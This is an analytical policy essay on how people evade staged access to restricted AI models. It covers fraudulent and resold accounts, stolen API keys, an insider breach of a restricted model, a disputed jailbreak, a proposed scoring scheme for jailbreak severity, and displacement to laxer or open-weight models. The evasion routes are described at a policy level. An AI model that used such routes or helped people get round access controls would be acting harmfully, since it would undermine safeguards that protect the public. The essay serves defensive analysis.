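Someone banned by OpenAI can try Anthropic or Google the same day. If companies shared the names of people they had banned for serious misuse, re-entry would be harder. In the worked example, cutting the chance of re-entry from 0.5 to 0.25 would reduce the average number of harmful acts from 20 to about 13.

A shared list would also make mistaken bans worse. Someone wrongly banned by one company can currently go to a competitor, but with automatic sharing they could lose every major AI service at once. Winning an appeal would help only if every company that had copied the entry deleted it. The companies also ban people for different reasons. Using Claude from an unsupported country isn't evidence that someone is dangerous, so bans for it don't belong on a list meant to stop attackers.

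The companies would need a reliable way to recognize the same person. Email addresses are too easy to replace, and names are too common. Numbers from identity documents work better, but scrambling them with a standard hash function wouldn't protect them. There are only a few billion possible US passport numbers, so anyone who stole the list could scramble them all and look for matches. A secret key would prevent this as long as the key didn't leak too. Most users of ordinary accounts have never shown a document, so at first the list would mainly cover people who had applied for higher tiers or had faced an identity check.

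Companies could limit the damage by listing only cases of serious harm that a human reviewer has confirmed, removing entries after a fixed period, and telling people they are listed. A match could lead to a closer review instead of an automatic ban. This would stop fewer offenders, but one company's mistake would no longer be enough to shut someone out everywhere.

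## How staged access is evaded

People who can't get a capability honestly can lie about who they are, use someone else's access, trick the model or switch to a different one. The table sorts these routes by what fails in each case.

| Route | What fails | Who bears the cost | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or borrowed identity | The check at admission | People whose documents or cards someone misuses | Identity checks when an account looks suspicious |
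| Shared or resold account | The link between the approved user and the real one | Buyers, whose conversations the reseller can read | Tracing whole networks of accounts |
| Stolen credentials | The login | The owner, who gets the bill and the blame | Keys that work only from approved networks |
| Vetted insider | Trust in an approved person or firm | The organization that vouched for them | Personal logins and usage records |
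| Jailbreak | The safety classifier | Honest users, if the provider widens its filter | Fast repairs and monitoring |
| Laxer provider or open-weight model | The whole scheme | Future victims | Common standards for hosted models, faster patching for the rest |

### False identities and resold accounts

In the largest documented cases, Anthropic says Chinese AI companies used Claude's answers to train their own models, although it doesn't allow use from China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

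| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

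The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, 12 times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

Many of the accounts came from proxy services, which open them in bulk under false names and resell the access. Other customers of these services include a studio in China that got access for more than 20 dating apps. The apps claimed that every profile was human, but their AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Researchers at institutions that Anthropic associates with hostile states also evade its location rules. In 30 days of their activity, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

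Buyers of resold access also take risks. Resellers often save customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies. One group advertised cheap Claude access, secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' logins.

Banning accounts one by one does little to stop such networks. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's pools, the traffic quickly moved to the other. Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to the organization behind them, and it can require identity verification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. This makes each new account harder to open, because the network needs a real person with a real document. But the network can still use someone else's identity. A criminal group in the September report tricked people into completing genuine identity checks on other services and then took over their verified sessions.

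These campaigns are weak evidence against vetted tiers. They targeted models open to the public, and Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

### Stolen credentials

An API key is a code that lets software use a model through an account, so a thief with an approved user's key skips the admission process. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used another stolen key for about three weeks.

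The attackers used customers' keys, so the customers had to pay for the usage and could look responsible for the attacks. A provider that bans an account because its key was used in an attack may be punishing a victim, so it needs to ask the owner before making the ban final.

Another criminal group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. After stealing keys from one vendor, it attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model. Anthropic says none of the routes worked.

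OpenAI accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from approved network addresses, so someone who steals only the access key cannot use the model. An intruder who controls a computer inside the approved network might still be able to use it. Such limits are easier to impose on a few vetted organizations than on every developer who uses an ordinary model.

### The Mythos Preview breach

The clearest reported case of unauthorized access to a restricted model involved a person who already had some access. In April 2026, members of a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where to find the model. The group had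 not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access when Bloomberg published the story.

Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The harm seems to have been small, but only because these users didn't want to attack anyone. Choosing the approved organizations carefully didn't stop someone who came in through a contractor. Individual logins and a daily check of who was using the model might have exposed the group sooner.

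Attackers can also build a respectable record. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting software flaws to two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. Reporting a flaw can count toward approval for Red Team Access, so genuine reports from a criminal could help a firm qualify. A reviewer who sees only the reported flaw would have no reason to suspect extortion, which makes monitoring after admission more important.

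### The Amazon report on Fable 5

A jailbreak lets a user get a blocked answer without access to a higher tier. Underground markets now sell jailbroken models, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), so not every attacker has to develop a jailbreak. But some jailbreaks unlock very little, and the dispute over Fable 5 in June shows that it can be hard to agree on how serious one is.

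On June 11 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites sources who said the researchers had reached parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. A government order on June 12 led Anthropic to shut down both models.

Anthropic gives a much milder account, in which Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

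More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, writing that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks," according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The same story gives a reason for officials' concern. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner was describing what the unrestricted model could do in a test, whereas Amazon's report concerned how much of that ability someone could access through Fable 5.

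The published evidence suggests they could reach very little. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report can repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair and found both versions extraordinarily strong.

Weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, but this doesn't show what else the same technique could have got it to do. An attacker could have tried it on harder flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders can't easily check this.

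### Scoring a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
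| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or its finder keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

In the draft Anthropic published, the scores add up to a severity level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. The Amazon finding would presumably get level 0 if Anthropic's tests were right.

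The draft illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that December, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Now that every security scanner can detect the flaw, the same jailbreak would score 0.

This comparison is sensible, but it causes a problem when the other tools are also hosted models. If three companies' models can all do something dangerous, a jailbreak of any one of them scores 0, so none of the companies has much reason to fix its own model first. A better baseline would be what people can do with open-weight models and other tools that nobody can withdraw. Then the companies would still have a reason to fix a weakness they shared.

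If reviewers stop scoring a jailbreak when its capability gain is zero, they never consider how broadly it works. This can happen when the first examples are easy tasks, so reviewers should test a new technique on harder tasks before they score its capability gain.

### Moving to another model

Users who meet strong safeguards on one model can switch to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of leading US models before it released its GLM 5.3 model. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, so Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

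This is a rare direct observation of displacement. Anthropic protected Fable, but Zhipu could continue with a competitor's best model, so the safeguard probably prevented much less copying than one would infer from Anthropic's own records. Hosted providers could reduce displacement by agreeing on a minimum standard.

No agreement between providers can restrict a model that attackers run on their own computers. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency explained in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) how to defend against "agentic offensive frameworks," programs that use AI agents to find and attack weak systems. Many of these programs began as tools for authorized security testing.

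*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to AI attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect for now.

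Restricting the strongest models does little to prevent attacks like these, because cheap models are good enough. Providers can act only against resellers, so how much they can do depends on how many of the attackers bought resold access rather than used open models.

AI companies' own records aren't enough to answer that question. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos in the cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of that period. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

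### How long a gate protects

An access gate protects people from a capability only until an equivalent is freely available. For hacking, the lag between hosted and open-weight models depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, GPT-5.2 in mid-December and the open-weight Kimi 2.5 in late January 2026. According to the national security site Lawfare, an independent evaluation found that Kimi "performs competitively on structured cyber security tasks" but was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. The lag was two months or less for structured tasks and longer for the skills the higher tiers are meant to control.

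Later reports suggest that open models are catching up on the harder skills too. In July, researchers told Axios that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open-weight models could soon match Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. A reasonable estimate is that open models lag by a few months on most security work and somewhat longer on the hardest, but one dated comparison and a few general judgments don't support anything more precise.

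Fraudulent accounts may shorten the lag. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used answers harvested from Claude to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. In Anthropic's own research, models trained on a frontier model's answers gained dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when those answers contained little about either subject. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic competes with these companies and has a reason to emphasize the danger. If it is right, though, a company that wants to restrict a capability has to prevent large-scale copying of its public model as well as block questions about that capability.

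While open models catch up, the strongest models keep improving. On December 1 the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A company that restricts such a model starts a new period of protection, even if its restrictions on an earlier model no longer protect anyone.

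### Futile or worth the time

The short lag could mean that gates are futile. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that AI companies' guardrails won't work in the long term because people will be able to use smaller, cheaper open models. He also worries that AI could remove a natural safeguard. Doctors and engineers know how to kill people, but they absorb a moral code during the long training that teaches them how, and AI can give someone the knowledge without that training.

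The other conclusion is that a gate gives defenders time to repair their systems. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix the same share of the remaining flaws each month:

remaining flaws = 1,000 × (1 − share fixed each month)^months

The table shows how many flaws would be left when attackers got an equivalent model.

| Share fixed each month | 2-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
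|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 903 | 735 | 540 |
| 15% | 723 | 377 | 142 |
| 30% | 490 | 118 | 14 |

A two-month delay helps very little if defenders are slow, but at the fastest rate they fix half of the flaws in that time. Tripling the repair rate from 5 to 15 percent a month helps about as much as tripling the delay. Defenders have some control over their repair rate, but an AI company can't control when someone else will publish an equivalent model.

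Some evidence suggests that defenders are using the time. The US government used Mythos to find vulnerabilities in its own classified systems. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by early November major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

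We don't know how many of those repairs depended on restricted access. Defenders also use public models to find flaws, and nobody can observe how many repairs they would have made if Mythos had been open to everyone from the start.

A published patch also protects only people who install it. The NCSC has warned organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Small organizations may struggle to keep up, and each patch can help attackers work out the flaw it fixes. A head start for software makers could therefore leave customers who are slow to install patches worse off, at least for a few weeks.

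The attacks the NCSC reported later in November mostly exploited older problems. A forgotten key or unprotected interface may have been there for years, so restricting access for another few months won't help unless the owner looks for the problem. The NCSC said standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses aren't yet reliable enough.

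The case for delay is strongest for newly discovered flaws in software that its makers update quickly, and weakest for routine attacks that a cheap model can already carry out. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, so a delay there may still be valuable, but only if governments and companies use it for slower work such as developing vaccines, screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks earlier.
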